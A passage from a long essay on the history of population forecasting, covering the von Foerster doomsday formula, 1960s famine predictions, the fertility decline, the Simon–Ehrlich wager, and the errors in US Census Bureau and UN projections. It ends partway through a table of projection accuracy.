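Even the figure of nineteen centuries is an exaggeration. The formula gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ and 126 million for the year 500, but Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues put the population at nearly 200 million, with hardly any growth, for more than five hundred years around the Roman period.

Yakovenko re-analyzed population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that hyperbolic growth of the kind von Foerster described began only around 1700. Population grew almost exponentially until 3000 BCE, then accelerated slowly along a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. If growth had stayed on that curve, the world would have only 0.8 billion people today. Around 1693, growth switched to a much faster curve that reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, although most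 historians date the start of industrialization several decades later.

This undercuts the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster in 1700 with accurate data would have predicted infinite population eleven centuries after 2026, because the trend that led to the 2026 date had barely begun.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues compiled 206 population figures and reached a similar starting date by studying the percentage growth rate instead of the totals. They find that the 1960 formula describes about 290 years of the industrial era very well, but that the pattern reversed about six decades ago. Yakovenko, who works mainly with totals, places the departure after 2000. The two dates differ largely because a change in the growth rate takes time to show up in the totals, which is also why the formula still looked sound in 1987.

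Yakovenko adds a term that keeps 1/N from reaching zero, so population peaks instead of becoming infinite. The resulting curve rises to 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average decline of 1.1 percent a year. The fall mirrors the rise only because of the term he chose, and nothing in that term represents births or deaths.

The UN's count of about 8.3 billion is already above that peak. The World Bank data Yakovenko used run slightly lower, at 8.06 billion in 2023. But the world is still adding roughly 70 million people a year, so the World Bank figure should also pass his maximum around the original doomsday date, four years before he expected growth to stop.

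## Famine predictions of the 1960s and why population growth slowed

Von Foerster and his co-authors expected food production to keep pace with population for at least three generations. Within a few years, several well-known writers believed the opposite. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the country relied on American wheat to avoid a famine. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that hunger would overwhelm many poor countries by the mid-1970s. They advised the United States to stop sending food to the countries it could not save, and they counted India among them.

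### What the forecasters claimed

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, reached a far larger audience with *The Population Bomb*, published in May 1968. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the book opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. It had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971, according to The Conversation, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than twenty times.

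Ehrlich put dates on several of his predictions, so they are easy to check. EBSCO's *The Population Bomb* notes that he expected vast famines sometime between 1970 and 1985. In late 1967 he wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. *Population decline*, a review article on falling birth rates, quotes a 1971 speech in which he described the United Kingdom of 2000 as a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry people.

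| Ehrlich's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million people between 1970 and 1985 |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell from about 13 per 1,000 people a year to about 8 today |
| India cannot feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India had added that many by the early 1980s, without a mass famine |
| Britain has 70 million hungry people in 2000 | Britain had 59 million people and plenty of food |

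The famines of those years were terrible, especially in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, but war and government policy caused much of the suffering. Ehrlich's predicted death toll was about a hundred times the actual one.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) took a more careful approach. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources, and they ran it under many assumptions. In the "standard run", they assumed no major change in how the world economy worked. Resources became so costly to extract that industry shrank, farming declined with it, and a rising death rate reduced the population during the twenty-first century. When they doubled the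 supply of resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they limited families to two children on average and stopped industrial capital from growing, the model was stable only until dwindling resources reduced industrial output. It reached a lasting steady state only when they also added measures such as recycling and pollution control.

*The Limits to Growth* presented these runs as scenarios that showed how the system tends to behave, and said they were not exact predictions. Even the standard run put the fall in population well into this century, so the fact that it hasn't happened yet doesn't refute the model. But the book also made some ordinary forecasts. It forecast around 7 billion people in 2000 unless mortality rose sharply, and the actual number was 6.2 billion. It also calculated that the population would quadruple in sixty years if death rates kept falling and the world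 had no more success in lowering fertility than before. That would mean almost 15 billion people in 2030. Worldometer gives the UN's current projection for that year as 8.6 billion.

### What constant growth would have meant

The world had 3.53 billion people in 1968, according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and the number was growing by about 2.1 percent a year. If that rate had continued for the 58 years to 2026, the population would now be:

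3.53 × 1.021^58 ≈ 11.8 billion

The UN projects a world population of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a figure of 8.2 billion. Constant growth would therefore have produced about 3.5 billion more people than there are.

Nearly all of that gap opened after 1990. At the 1968 growth rate, the population would have reached 5.6 billion in 1990, less than 5 percent above the actual 5.3 billion. As with the doomsday formula, the slowdown barely showed in the totals for decades.

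The date when growth began to slow depends on the data. Roodman put the peak growth rate at 2.1 percent in 1968, but Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) puts it at 2.3 percent in 1963. China's famine of 1959 to 1961, the deadliest of the century, helps explain the earlier date. It killed tens of millions of people and caused births to collapse, then surge once food returned. It changed world population growth for only a few years. In the World Bank series, the world added 41 million people between 1960 and 1961 but 67 million between 1962 and 1963.

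### Fewer births, not more deaths

The lasting slowdown is part of the demographic transition, which the United Nations divides into stages. Death rates fall first, particularly among children. Women keep having as many babies as before, so population growth speeds up. Later, birth rates also fall, but births still greatly outnumber deaths, and the population keeps growing quickly. Growth slows as the two rates converge at a much lower level, and the population may eventually shrink.

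Demographers in the 1960s knew this pattern from Europe and North America. This is partly why the UN's 1968 projection of world population in 1980 was off by less than 1 percent (Our World in Data, *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years*, 2023), although its projection for 2000 was too high.

Population growth slowed because birth rates fell, and hunger had little to do with it. In the late 1960s the world had roughly 34 births and 13 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grew by 2.1 percent a year. There are now about 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year, according to Our World in Data. That works out to 16 births and a little under 8 deaths per 1,000 people, or growth of just over 0.8 percent. The fall in deaths alone would have raised the growth rate by about half a percentage point, but births fell so much that growth still dropped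 by more than half.

Birth rates generally fell most in countries where people were becoming richer and better fed, and they have stayed highest in some of the poorest. This suggests that hunger was not the main cause of the decline, though it could have reduced births without raising deaths if poor men had postponed marriage when food was scarce, as Malthus expected. The forecasters were right that rapid growth would have to end, but mostly wrong about what would end it. Ehrlich argued for fewer births as the humane alternative to more deaths, but he thought the change would come too late to prevent mass starvation.

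### Why people had fewer children

As child mortality fell, parents needed fewer births to reach a given family size. To end up with four surviving children, a couple must have five on average if one child in five dies, but only 4.2 if one in twenty-five dies. In 1950, more than one in five of the world's children died before the age of five. The UN counts fewer than 5 million such deaths in 2023, under 4 percent of a year's births.

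This effect cannot explain the whole decline, because the couple in the example still raises four children. Growth slows only if parents also want fewer surviving children, and one likely reason they do is the cost of raising them. A child on a small farm can help with the animals and the harvest from an early age, and may later support elderly parents. In a city, parents pay for more housing, food and years of schooling before a child earns anything. About a third of people lived in towns and cities in the 1960s, and more than half do now.

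Schooling for girls tends to delay marriage and first births, gives women better access to information about contraception, and raises the wage they would give up by leaving work to care for children. Richer families also educate their daughters for longer, so a simple comparison of educated and uneducated women would exaggerate the effect of schooling on fertility. In a 2008 study, the economists Una Osili and Bridget Long reduced this problem by comparing Nigerian regions and age groups that gained different amounts of schooling from the introduction of free primary education in 1976. Each extra year of schooling reduced the number of children a woman had before age 25 by about 0.26.

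Contraception made it easier for people to have the number of children they wanted. The United States approved the pill in 1960, and the intrauterine device (IUD) spread during the same decade. Modern methods helped, but birth rates could fall without them. French birth rates began to fall in the eighteenth century, and much of Europe followed in the nineteenth, when couples relied mainly on withdrawal, abstinence and abortion.

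Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributed, partly because child survival, schooling and urbanization often rose together. But all the causes were measurable in the 1960s, and most were already changing in ways that lead to smaller families.

### Why the slowdown took so long

World fertility started falling in the second half of the 1960s, but the growth rate barely changed for another two decades. The table uses UN estimates reproduced in *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024). Growth figures are yearly averages over the five years before each date.

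| Year | Children per woman | Growth rate | People added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5.07 | 2.03% | 64 million |
| 1970 | 4.83 | 2.07% | 72 million |
| 1975 | 4.08 | 1.96% | 75 million |
| 1980 | 3.74 | 1.79% | 75 million |
| 1985 | 3.52 | 1.83% | 84 million |
| 1990 | 3.31 | 1.82% | 92 million |
| 1995 | 2.89 | 1.57% | 86 million |

Between 1970 and 1990, fertility fell by 31 percent while the growth rate fell by only 12 percent. The number of people added each year rose by more than a quarter. Longer lives contributed to this, and population momentum was also very important.

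In a hypothetical country without migration, everybody lives to 75 and has children at about 25. Women have four children each, so every generation is twice as large as the one before. The country has 4 million people under 25, 2 million aged 25 to 49 and 1 million aged 50 to 74, a total of 7 million. Then women suddenly start having only two children each, enough to replace themselves and their partners.

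After 25 years, the 4 million young people have had 4 million children. The two older groups now have 4 million and 2 million people, so the total is 10 million. After another 25 years, all three groups have 4 million people, and the population stays at 12 million. It has grown by 71 percent since fertility fell to the replacement level.

*Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009) describes how past trends in births and deaths left high-fertility countries with very young populations. A young population can keep growing even after fertility falls to the replacement level, an effect called momentum. The United Nations puts world fertility in 2024 at 2.25 children per woman, close to the replacement level, yet expects momentum to add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, which is 79 percent of the total increase it projects.

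The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026, but their model projects that the world's population won't peak until 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

Because of this delay, fertility was a much better early indicator than total population or yearly growth. Average fertility fell by more than one child per woman between 1965 and 1980, but in 1980 the annual increase in population was still near its record and about to rise further.

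### How food production kept up

Lower fertility came too late to prevent famine in the 1970s, because most of the people who needed food then were already alive when Ehrlich wrote. Farmers had to grow more food, and new wheat and rice varieties, together with more fertilizer and irrigation, made that possible. Their spread across much of Asia and Latin America is known as the Green Revolution.

Nitrogen fertilizer makes cereals grow bigger heads of grain, but traditional wheat and rice plants were tall and tended to fall over under the extra weight. Norman Borlaug, an American plant scientist who worked in Mexico from 1944, crossed local wheat with short Japanese varieties. The new plants had stiff stems that could hold up heavy heads, and they put more of their growth into grain instead of straw. Many also ripened quickly and did not depend on a particular day length, so farmers could grow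 them at different latitudes and sometimes harvest two crops a year. Irrigation made the investment in seed and fertilizer less risky.

World cereal yields rose from about 1.4 tonnes per hectare in 1961 to more than 4 tonnes in the early 2020s, according to UN farm statistics. Population grew more slowly, by a factor of about 2.6, and farmers increased the area under cereals by less than a fifth.

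Population growth slowed because schooling, city life and contraception lowered the number of births. Over the same period, higher yields raised the number of people the land could feed. The higher yields did not cause the slowdown and, if anything, increased growth at first because fewer people died. A forecaster who expected only one of these changes would still have had reason to worry, as Borlaug did. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the new crops had given the world about thirty years to curb population growth.

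*The Limits to Growth* calculated that known copper reserves would last 21 years if consumption kept growing exponentially, or 48 years if the reserves were five times as large. But reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit. Exploration and better mining methods keep adding to them, and known copper reserves are now about three times as large as in 1970, despite half a century of mining. The book included the second figure to allow for this growth, but neither figure gives the date when copper will run out.

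### Whether the warnings prevented the famine

A forecast is self-defeating if people respond to it in a way that stops it from coming true. Ehrlich later acknowledged that he had underestimated the Green Revolution, but argued that lower birth rates, which his book had called for, also helped avoid famine. *Population decline* credits the book with inspiring a generation of biologists to study how to regulate human fertility. If warnings led to better contraceptives and crops, it would be unfair to count the failed forecasts as simple errors.

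But this defense doesn't fit what Ehrlich wrote in 1968. He said that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate, which rules out a rescue by family planning or farm research. The timing doesn't fit very well either. India had run a national family-planning program since 1952, and *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* describes it as already vigorous in 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson sent wheat on condition that India speed up the program. Borlaug's wheat was already spreading in India and Pakistan when Ehrlich's book appeared, and William Gaud, an American aid official, had coined the term "green revolution" two months earlier.

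Earlier warnings deserve more credit. Governments and charitable foundations had worried about hunger since the 1940s, and this was one reason they paid for crop research and birth control. It is hard to know how much slower progress would have been without that worry.

Fertility in Brazil fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to a little over two in 2000, although the government never ran a major national campaign to reduce births. Mexico started from a somewhat higher level and began a national program in 1974, and its fertility was still slightly above Brazil's in 2000. Brazil's decline shows that a country could go through most of the fertility transition without an official population target. Access to contraception may still have mattered, since private clinics provided it in Brazil.

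A controlled program in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, gives a better estimate of what family planning can add. From 1977, health workers visited women at home in about half of the area's villages and offered them a choice of contraceptives, while the other villages received only the ordinary government services. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1996, fertility was roughly 15 percent lower in the villages with home visits. But it had also fallen substantially in the comparison villages. At least in Matlab, family planning therefore seems to have sped up a decline that also had other causes.

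The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that the number of children women wanted explained about 90 percent of the differences in fertility between countries. If so, programs that only supply contraceptives can have little effect on fertility. His critics answered that access to contraceptives still matters a great deal to women who want to avoid a pregnancy, and that programs may also change how many children people want.

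Global population growth slowed mainly because of decisions about births, but governments coerced some of those decisions. Indian officials carried out more than 8 million sterilizations in 1976–77, during a period of emergency rule, and threatened many men with the loss of jobs, housing or other benefits if they refused. China pushed couples to marry later and have fewer children in the 1970s. Its fertility fell during that decade from about six births per woman to below three, which made up a large part of the world's decline. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, after this drop.

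Programs that officials called voluntary could also cause harm. Merchant's *Building the Population Bomb* (2021) describes clinics that fitted women with IUDs and then closed, so the women had nobody to treat complications or remove the devices when they wanted children. She argues that both moderate and extreme advocates of population control drew attention away from the economic causes of poverty by blaming it on family size. Demsas's *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) criticizes Ehrlich for supporting compulsory sterilization in India and for suggesting the United States send helicopters and surgical instruments.

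Demographers had doubts about the argument from the beginning. *Attending to history in climate change–demography research* cites a 1968 speech by Ansley Coale, who had also criticized the doomsday formula. Coale said that a US population half the size could still ruin its water and air if it discharged waste without restriction. He and many of his colleagues favored direct regulation of pollution. Policies that restrict people's lives need stronger evidence than an extrapolated trend, especially when other measures would deal with the damage.

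### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980, the economist Julian Simon challenged Ehrlich to bet on whether raw materials would become scarcer. Simon thought that shortages would push up prices, which would encourage people to find new supplies, waste less and invent substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich's side the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him.

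World population grew by about 880 million during the decade, yet the inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell. Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07 because the metals had lost more than half their real value.

Simon's reasoning about prices was sound, but he was also lucky with his dates. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a recession soon reduced demand. Tin fell sharply after 1985, when an international agreement that had supported its price collapsed. In *Luck or skill?* (2010), the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than Simon.

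Those results don't vindicate the famine forecasts, because a rise in the price of tungsten is almost no evidence of whether people have enough to eat. Metal prices also respond to wars, recessions and producers' agreements, which can easily hide the effect of population over ten years. Ehrlich would have lost a bet on the world death rate or on grain production per person, either of which would have tested his 1968 claims much more directly.

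## Official forecasts that misjudged birth rates

Government demographers worked more carefully than Pearl or Ehrlich. They projected each age group separately, studied why birth rates changed, and usually published a range of forecasts. But they still had to guess how many children women would have. American officials guessed too low in the 1940s and too high in the 1960s. United Nations demographers have repeatedly expected fertility to recover in countries where it kept falling.

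### The 1947 forecasts

*Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975* (Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel, 1947) put the country's 1970 population at between 152 and 177 million. The census that year counted 203 million.

In late 1942, Pascal Whelpton and a colleague projected that the United States would have at most 137.7 million people in April 1945. The population turned out to be 139.3 million, mainly because births rose during the war. After that forecast fell short, Whelpton and his new co-authors raised their estimate of births for the next few years but barely changed their long-term assumptions.

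Their main reason was the long decline in family size. In 1800 there were 1,342 children under five for every 1,000 white women aged 20 to 44, and by 1940 there were only 419. They ruled out falling marriage rates as a cause because marriage had become more common since 1890. They estimated that stillbirths could account for about 1 percent of the decline and sterility for perhaps 5 to 10 percent. They concluded that most of it came from couples deliberately limiting their families, and they expected the practice to keep spreading to groups that still had many children.

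The forecasters attributed the wartime rise in births mostly to prosperity. The marriage rate in one year had a correlation of 0.90 with the rate of first births in the next, and both rose when jobs were plentiful. Such a rise could easily reverse when the economy weakened.

Whelpton and colleagues also refused to extend a fitted curve. Many such curves implied fewer than one child per woman by 2000, which they thought absurdly low. They chose these assumptions instead, for white women born in the United States, and based those for other women on them:

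| Assumption | Children per woman, 1960 | 1975 | 2000 | US population in 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.80 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 152 million |
| Medium | 2.06 | 1.97 | 1.90 | 160–169 million |
| High | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 170–177 million |

The population ranges reflect different assumptions about immigration and births in the late 1940s. Even the high assumption only kept fertility at its 1935 to 1944 average. The forecasters thought that anything encouraging larger families could at best offset the tendency towards smaller ones, so their range did not include a lasting rise in fertility.

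In a 1941 survey, young women's ideal family had 3.0 children on average, and by 1945 the figure was 3.3. The forecasters had this evidence, but they attributed the increase to the war and expected it to fade. That was a fair guess, because women had long had fewer children than they called ideal, but it led the forecasters to miss the coming baby boom.

By March 1947 the forecasters saw that births were surging. They added a forecast with more births before 1950, but advised readers to rely on the medium assumptions after that. They noted that yearly population growth had fallen by nearly 65 percent between 1923 and 1932, after the previous post-war boom, and thought the coming drop might be even larger.

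A much cruder method, projecting the recent growth rate forward, would have been more accurate. The population had grown by 1.12 percent a year from 1940 to 1945. Extending that rate from 139.6 million people in 1945 gives 184 million for 1970, which is 9 percent too low. The official forecasts were 13 to 25 percent too low.

### The baby boom and the higher forecasts

Births did not fall back. There were 85.9 births per 1,000 women of childbearing age in 1945, 101.9 in 1946 and 122.7 in 1957, according to *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, a later review by the Bureau's staff. At the 1957 rates, a woman would have had about 3.7 children in her lifetime. By the 1950 census, the population had passed the highest forecast made in 1947 for that year, as Wyman (2003) points out in *The Projection Problem*. In *The Expected Growth of Population in the United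 States*, Campbell expected it to reach the top figure for 1970 in June 1959, eleven years early.

The Social Security Administration separately made the same mistake. The Society Pages (2025) compares the agency's four 1946 projections with later censuses. By 1950, even the highest projection was too low.

Arthur Campbell, who worked at the same research foundation as Whelpton, traced much of the failure to the timing of births. A woman who puts off a child from 1935 to 1947 lowers the birth rate in the first year and raises it in the second, though her family ends up the same size. Many couples waited during the Depression and the war, then had their children in the late 1940s. At the same time, younger women were marrying and having children earlier, so two generations' births fell in the same few years.

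Whelpton responded by following women born in the same year through their whole childbearing lives, which removes the effect of timing. Married women born in the early 1870s who lived through their childbearing years had 4.4 children on average, and those born between 1906 and 1910 had 2.4. To estimate how many children younger women would have, Campbell and his colleagues interviewed a national sample of wives aged 18 to 39 in 1955. Those just starting their families expected to have about three children.

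That improved the method, and it produced much larger forecasts. Assuming three children per married woman, Campbell projected 239 million Americans in 1980, 312 million in 2000 and 575 million in 2050. These figures include people the census misses, so they are about 3.3 percent higher than comparable census counts.

He also predicted that the birth rate would drop in the 1960s, from about 24 to 20 per 1,000 people a year, because couples had had some of their children early, in the 1950s. He advised readers who saw reports of falling births not to "write off our long-range forecasts as improbable." This was sensible, but the first years of a permanent decline would look just like the temporary one he expected.

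### The fall that the new forecasts missed

The birth rate fell below 15 per 1,000 in the mid-1970s, lower than the range of 15 to 17 in Campbell's low assumption. Women were marrying later, more of them were working, and they had the pill and, from 1973, legal abortion nationwide. By 1976 total fertility was about 1.7 children per woman, less than half its peak.

The Census Bureau was slow to accept the fall in birth rates. Its new method followed groups of women and used surveys of how many children they expected to have, but women went on to have fewer than they had said. The forecasts starting from 1970 overestimated births by an average of 29 percent in their first five years. For the forecasts starting from 1963 and 1966, the average error eventually exceeded 40 percent. Wyman notes that the population in 1975 was below the lowest forecast the Bureau had made four years earlier.

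*Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models*, a chapter published by the National Academies, shows the pattern clearly. It gives the average error in the yearly growth rate for forecasts from different starting years. A negative error means the forecast growth was too slow.

| Starting year | Average error (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| 1945 | −0.95 |
| 1950 | −0.13 |
| 1955 | −0.07 |
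| 1960 | +0.35 |
| 1965 | +0.23 |
| 1970 | +0.20 |
| 1974 | −0.17 |
| 1982 | −0.03 |

Small yearly errors add up. The 1960 forecast overestimated annual growth by 0.52 percentage points over twenty years, so its projected population for 1980 was about 11 percent too large. Part of the error in the 1974 forecast was unrelated to births, because the 1980 census counted around 5 million more people than officials had estimated.

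The Bureau then lowered its assumption about lifetime births. In 1972 it had used several figures, the middle two being 2.5 and 2.1 children per woman. It chose 2.1 in 1974, 1.9 in 1982 and 1.8 in 1986. Births rose during the 1980s, so the last two figures were too low, and in the forecasts from 1991 the Bureau went back to 2.1.

### Simple extrapolation against the Census Bureau

In 1987 John Long, a demographer at the Census Bureau, compared the bureau's forecasts since 1945 with a simple rule that assumes the total population will keep growing at its latest rate. *Evaluating the Accuracy of U.S. Population Projection Models* reports that the rule was more accurate in 31 of 51 comparisons, over periods of 4 to 20 years.

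Assuming a constant growth rate worked better than the Bureau's method for forecasts made before 1955 and between 1966 and 1970. Before 1955, the Bureau kept expecting the baby boom to fade, while a constant growth rate carried some of it forward. In the late 1960s, growth had already slowed, and the Bureau expected more births than women went on to have. The chapter suggests that expert judgment lagged several years behind changes in fertility.

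The simple rule did worse between 1955 and 1966 and after 1970. It would have projected the baby boom's growth to continue indefinitely. Extending the growth of the 1950s for twenty years gives 252 million people in 1980, while the census counted 226.5 million. Campbell's medium forecast, after removing his allowance for people the census missed, was about 231 million, or 2 percent too high. He was partly lucky, because immigration was higher than he assumed and made up for some of the shortfall in births.

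The later *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* repeats the test with a different set of forecasts, including some from the 1990s. Assuming constant growth was more accurate than the Bureau's forecasts in 32 of 51 comparisons, but in about half of them the two methods' errors differed by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Assuming no change in the number of births was more accurate than every official forecast tested from before 1974, but the Bureau did better in 11 of 16 comparisons after that.

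These counts overstate the case for extrapolation. The comparisons overlap heavily, so a single missed turning point can spoil many of them. Constant growth also gives no estimate of how many children will need schools. Campbell could predict with near certainty that the number of Americans aged 18 to 21 would rise from 9 million in 1955 to about 16 million in 1975, because most of the 1975 group had already been born. Nathan Keyfitz examined projections for many countries, mostly by the UN, and found them far more accurate than constant growth.

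Still, the Bureau's detailed arithmetic did little to reduce the errors caused by a bad assumption about births. It was most useful when fertility was fairly stable, but a simple rule also tended to do well then.

### UN projections for countries with few births

In its 2000 revision, the UN assumed that fertility in places where it was already very low, such as South Korea, Hong Kong and Singapore, would rise towards the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman. Duncan and Wilson (2004) criticized this assumption in *Global Population Projections*. They saw no sign of this happening and thought it safer to assume that fertility would stay the same or keep falling.

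*Whiff after Whiff* (Resilience, 2024), by the physicist Tom Murphy, compares later UN revisions with what happened. The table combines his comparison, Duncan and Wilson's account, and more recent national or UN figures. All numbers are children per woman.

| Country | What the UN projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 2010 to 2017 revisions: a rise from about 1.2. 2019: a little further decline, then a rise. 2022: a rise from a lower level | 1.22 in 2010, 0.91 in 2019, 0.72 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024, about 0.80 in 2025 |
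| Finland | 2010 to 2017 revisions: a rise each time. 2019: a little further decline, then a rise | 1.86 in 2010, 1.36 in 2019, 1.25 in 2024 |
| China | 2000 revision: a rise from 1.8 to 1.9 by 2010–15. Later revisions: a slow recovery | 1.69 in 2010, 1.50 in 2019, about 1.0 in 2023 |

In 2019 and 2022 the UN lowered its near-term fertility projections for South Korea but still expected a recovery. Finland is in some ways more surprising, because demographers misjudged where fertility was going even though the country keeps excellent records and the UN had up-to-date figures.

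Murphy selected South Korea and Finland partly because their fertility declines from 2010 to 2019 were among the steepest. A sample chosen that way will contain many projections that were too high. But he also looked at the three most populous countries, regardless of their trend, and fertility in all of them fell faster than the UN expected. India's fertility had fallen to 2.11 by 2019, about six years earlier than the UN's 2000 revision had projected it would reach replacement level.

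Despite these misses, the UN's world total was not too high. In 2000 the UN projected 8.27 billion people for 2030, and the world had already reached about 8.3 billion by mid-2026. People lived longer than the UN had assumed, and fertility in much of Africa fell more slowly. Duncan and Wilson had thought the projection was more likely to be too high than too low.

### Why a recovery seemed likely

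The UN had a good reason to expect some recovery. Suppose women always have two children, but the average age at which they give birth rises by 0.1 years every year. Ten calendar years will then contain only nine years' worth of births, and the measured fertility rate will be 1.8. Once the average age stops rising, the rate returns to 2.0.

This effect, which Campbell had described for the 1930s, appeared again in Europe. In the 1980s and 1990s, women in many countries were having children at older ages, and fertility rose afterwards. Sweden's rate rose from 1.5 children per woman in 1999 to almost 2.0 in 2010, and Italy's rose from 1.2 in 1995 to about 1.45 in 2010. Forecasters in 2010 had just seen several very low rates recover.

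The UN built this experience into its statistical model that year. Without the random variation, the part for countries that have finished their long fertility decline is:

next fertility = μ + ρ × (current fertility − μ)

Here μ is the long-run fertility level, and ρ is the share of the gap between a country's current rate and μ that remains after five years. The UN set μ at 2.1 in its 2010 revision. If ρ is 0.9, a country's projected rate rises from 1.2 children per woman to 1.29 after five years, 1.51 after twenty and 1.71 after forty. From 2012 the UN estimated a separate long-run level for each country, and it still projected recoveries, but smaller ones.

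The model's projected recoveries were based on countries, mostly European, where fertility had already risen for two five-year periods in a row. Those countries are a risky guide to South Korea, where housing and private tutoring are expensive, mothers often struggle to return to good jobs, and few people have children outside marriage. Postponed births can also end up never happening, because a woman who waits until 40 may no longer be able to conceive or may have decided that she is happy without a child. Even Italy's fertility, which had recovered, was back down to 1.18 in 2024.

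There was also little reason to choose 2.1 as the long-run level. Wyman pointed out in 2003 that no known feedback holds fertility there. A fertility rate of 2.1 would keep a population's size steady, but a couple deciding whether to have another child has no reason to aim for it.

Wyman was more worried that fertility would stop falling too soon. He mentioned Bangladesh and Egypt, where it seemed stuck above three children per woman, and a recent plateau in India. Fertility has since fallen further in all three countries, to around two in Bangladesh and India. Wyman had rejected the UN's normal level, but that did not help him predict which way births would go.

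### The demographers' defence

Demographers often reply, as von Foerster did, that a projection is not a forecast. A group of American demographers writes in The Society Pages that the best starting guess is usually that future rates will resemble current ones, and that projections become less reliable the further ahead they go. The group also doubts predictions of population collapse that assume today's low birth rates will continue indefinitely. Experts in the 1930s expected low fertility to last, but the baby boom followed.

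That is a strong argument against treating any trend as permanent, but a weaker defence of the UN's assumptions for low-fertility countries. The UN projected that rates would change direction, not that they would stay close to current levels. It made this change its central path, which governments and journalists use far more than the alternatives. When the same assumption fails in revision after revision, the errors are evidence against it, even if all the calculations based on it are correct.

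A better defence is that the obvious alternatives would also have failed somewhere. Assuming constant fertility would have missed Sweden's rise and South Korea's further fall. Extending the decline would have done better in South Korea for a while, but a straight line through its figures for 2010 and 2019 reaches zero children per woman in about 2045.

### Returning to a normal level

In each case, experts treated the latest change as a departure from the norm. Whelpton and his colleagues expected births to return to their long downward trend. After the baby boom, forecasters treated a family of about three children as normal and thought the first fall in births was a matter of timing. The UN expected very low fertility to rise again. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has cited the UN's record in arguing against people who expect AI progress to level off.

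Expecting a return to normal is the opposite of naive extrapolation. In the UN model's equation, setting ρ to 1 keeps fertility at its latest value. A smaller ρ pulls the projection more strongly towards μ, the level the forecaster has chosen as normal. Extending a trend goes further than setting ρ to 1, because it assumes that the latest change will continue. Naive extrapolation fails when a change is temporary, while expecting a return to normal fails when the change lasts.

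Early data often cannot show whether a rise in births is temporary or lasting. In March 1947, Whelpton and colleagues suggested a sensible test. If most of the extra babies were first and second children, couples were probably catching up after the war, and births should soon drop sharply. If many were third or later children, families were getting larger. But they did not expect the birth-order figures until 1948, after their report had gone to press.

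Forecasters tend to correct their last error by moving their assumptions closer to recent experience, but fertility has often turned again soon after the new forecast. They came to see three children as normal during the baby boom, and fewer than two after births fell.

South Korea may be the next test of whether low fertility recovers. Marriages there have increased since the pandemic, and fertility rose in both 2024 and 2025, to 0.80 children per woman. That is still far below the levels the UN expected in 2010, but a forecaster who had concluded from the UN's mistakes that no recovery would come would have missed the rise.

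## How accurate population projections have been and how their uncertainty is stated

UN demographers misjudged fertility in many countries, yet their projections for the whole world have mostly been close. In 1958 they projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was 3.6 percent too high compared with the 6.06 billion they expected by 1998, according to the National Research Council's *The Accuracy of Past Projections* (2000). Later UN projections for 2000 were 1 to 7 percent too high, and only the 1968 projection missed by more than 4 percent. The projections were too high largely because fertility in several countries fell unexpectedly fast in the 1990s. By comparison, Pearl and Reed's forecast of the US population in 2000 was 34 percent too low.

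The record looks slightly better than it should because it starts in 1958 and leaves out the UN's first two forecasts, from 1951 and 1954. In *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, Keilman (1998) found that both forecasts started from a population that was too low and assumed growth that was too slow. Our World in Data notes that projections from the 1950s were often off by more than 10 percent.

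The 1958 projection was also partly lucky. For the late 1980s, it used a death rate of 17 per 1,000 people a year, when the actual rate was about 9, and a birth rate that was about 10 per 1,000 too high. These errors almost cancelled, so the projected growth rate was only about a quarter of a percentage point too high.

### Errors for single countries

Projections for single countries were much less accurate. The National Research Council's *Accuracy of Population Projections from the 1970s to the 1990s* (2000) compares nine sets of projections by the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau with later estimates. The table shows their average absolute errors alongside those of two simple rules.

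| Years ahead | Agencies' projections | Constant growth rate | Constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
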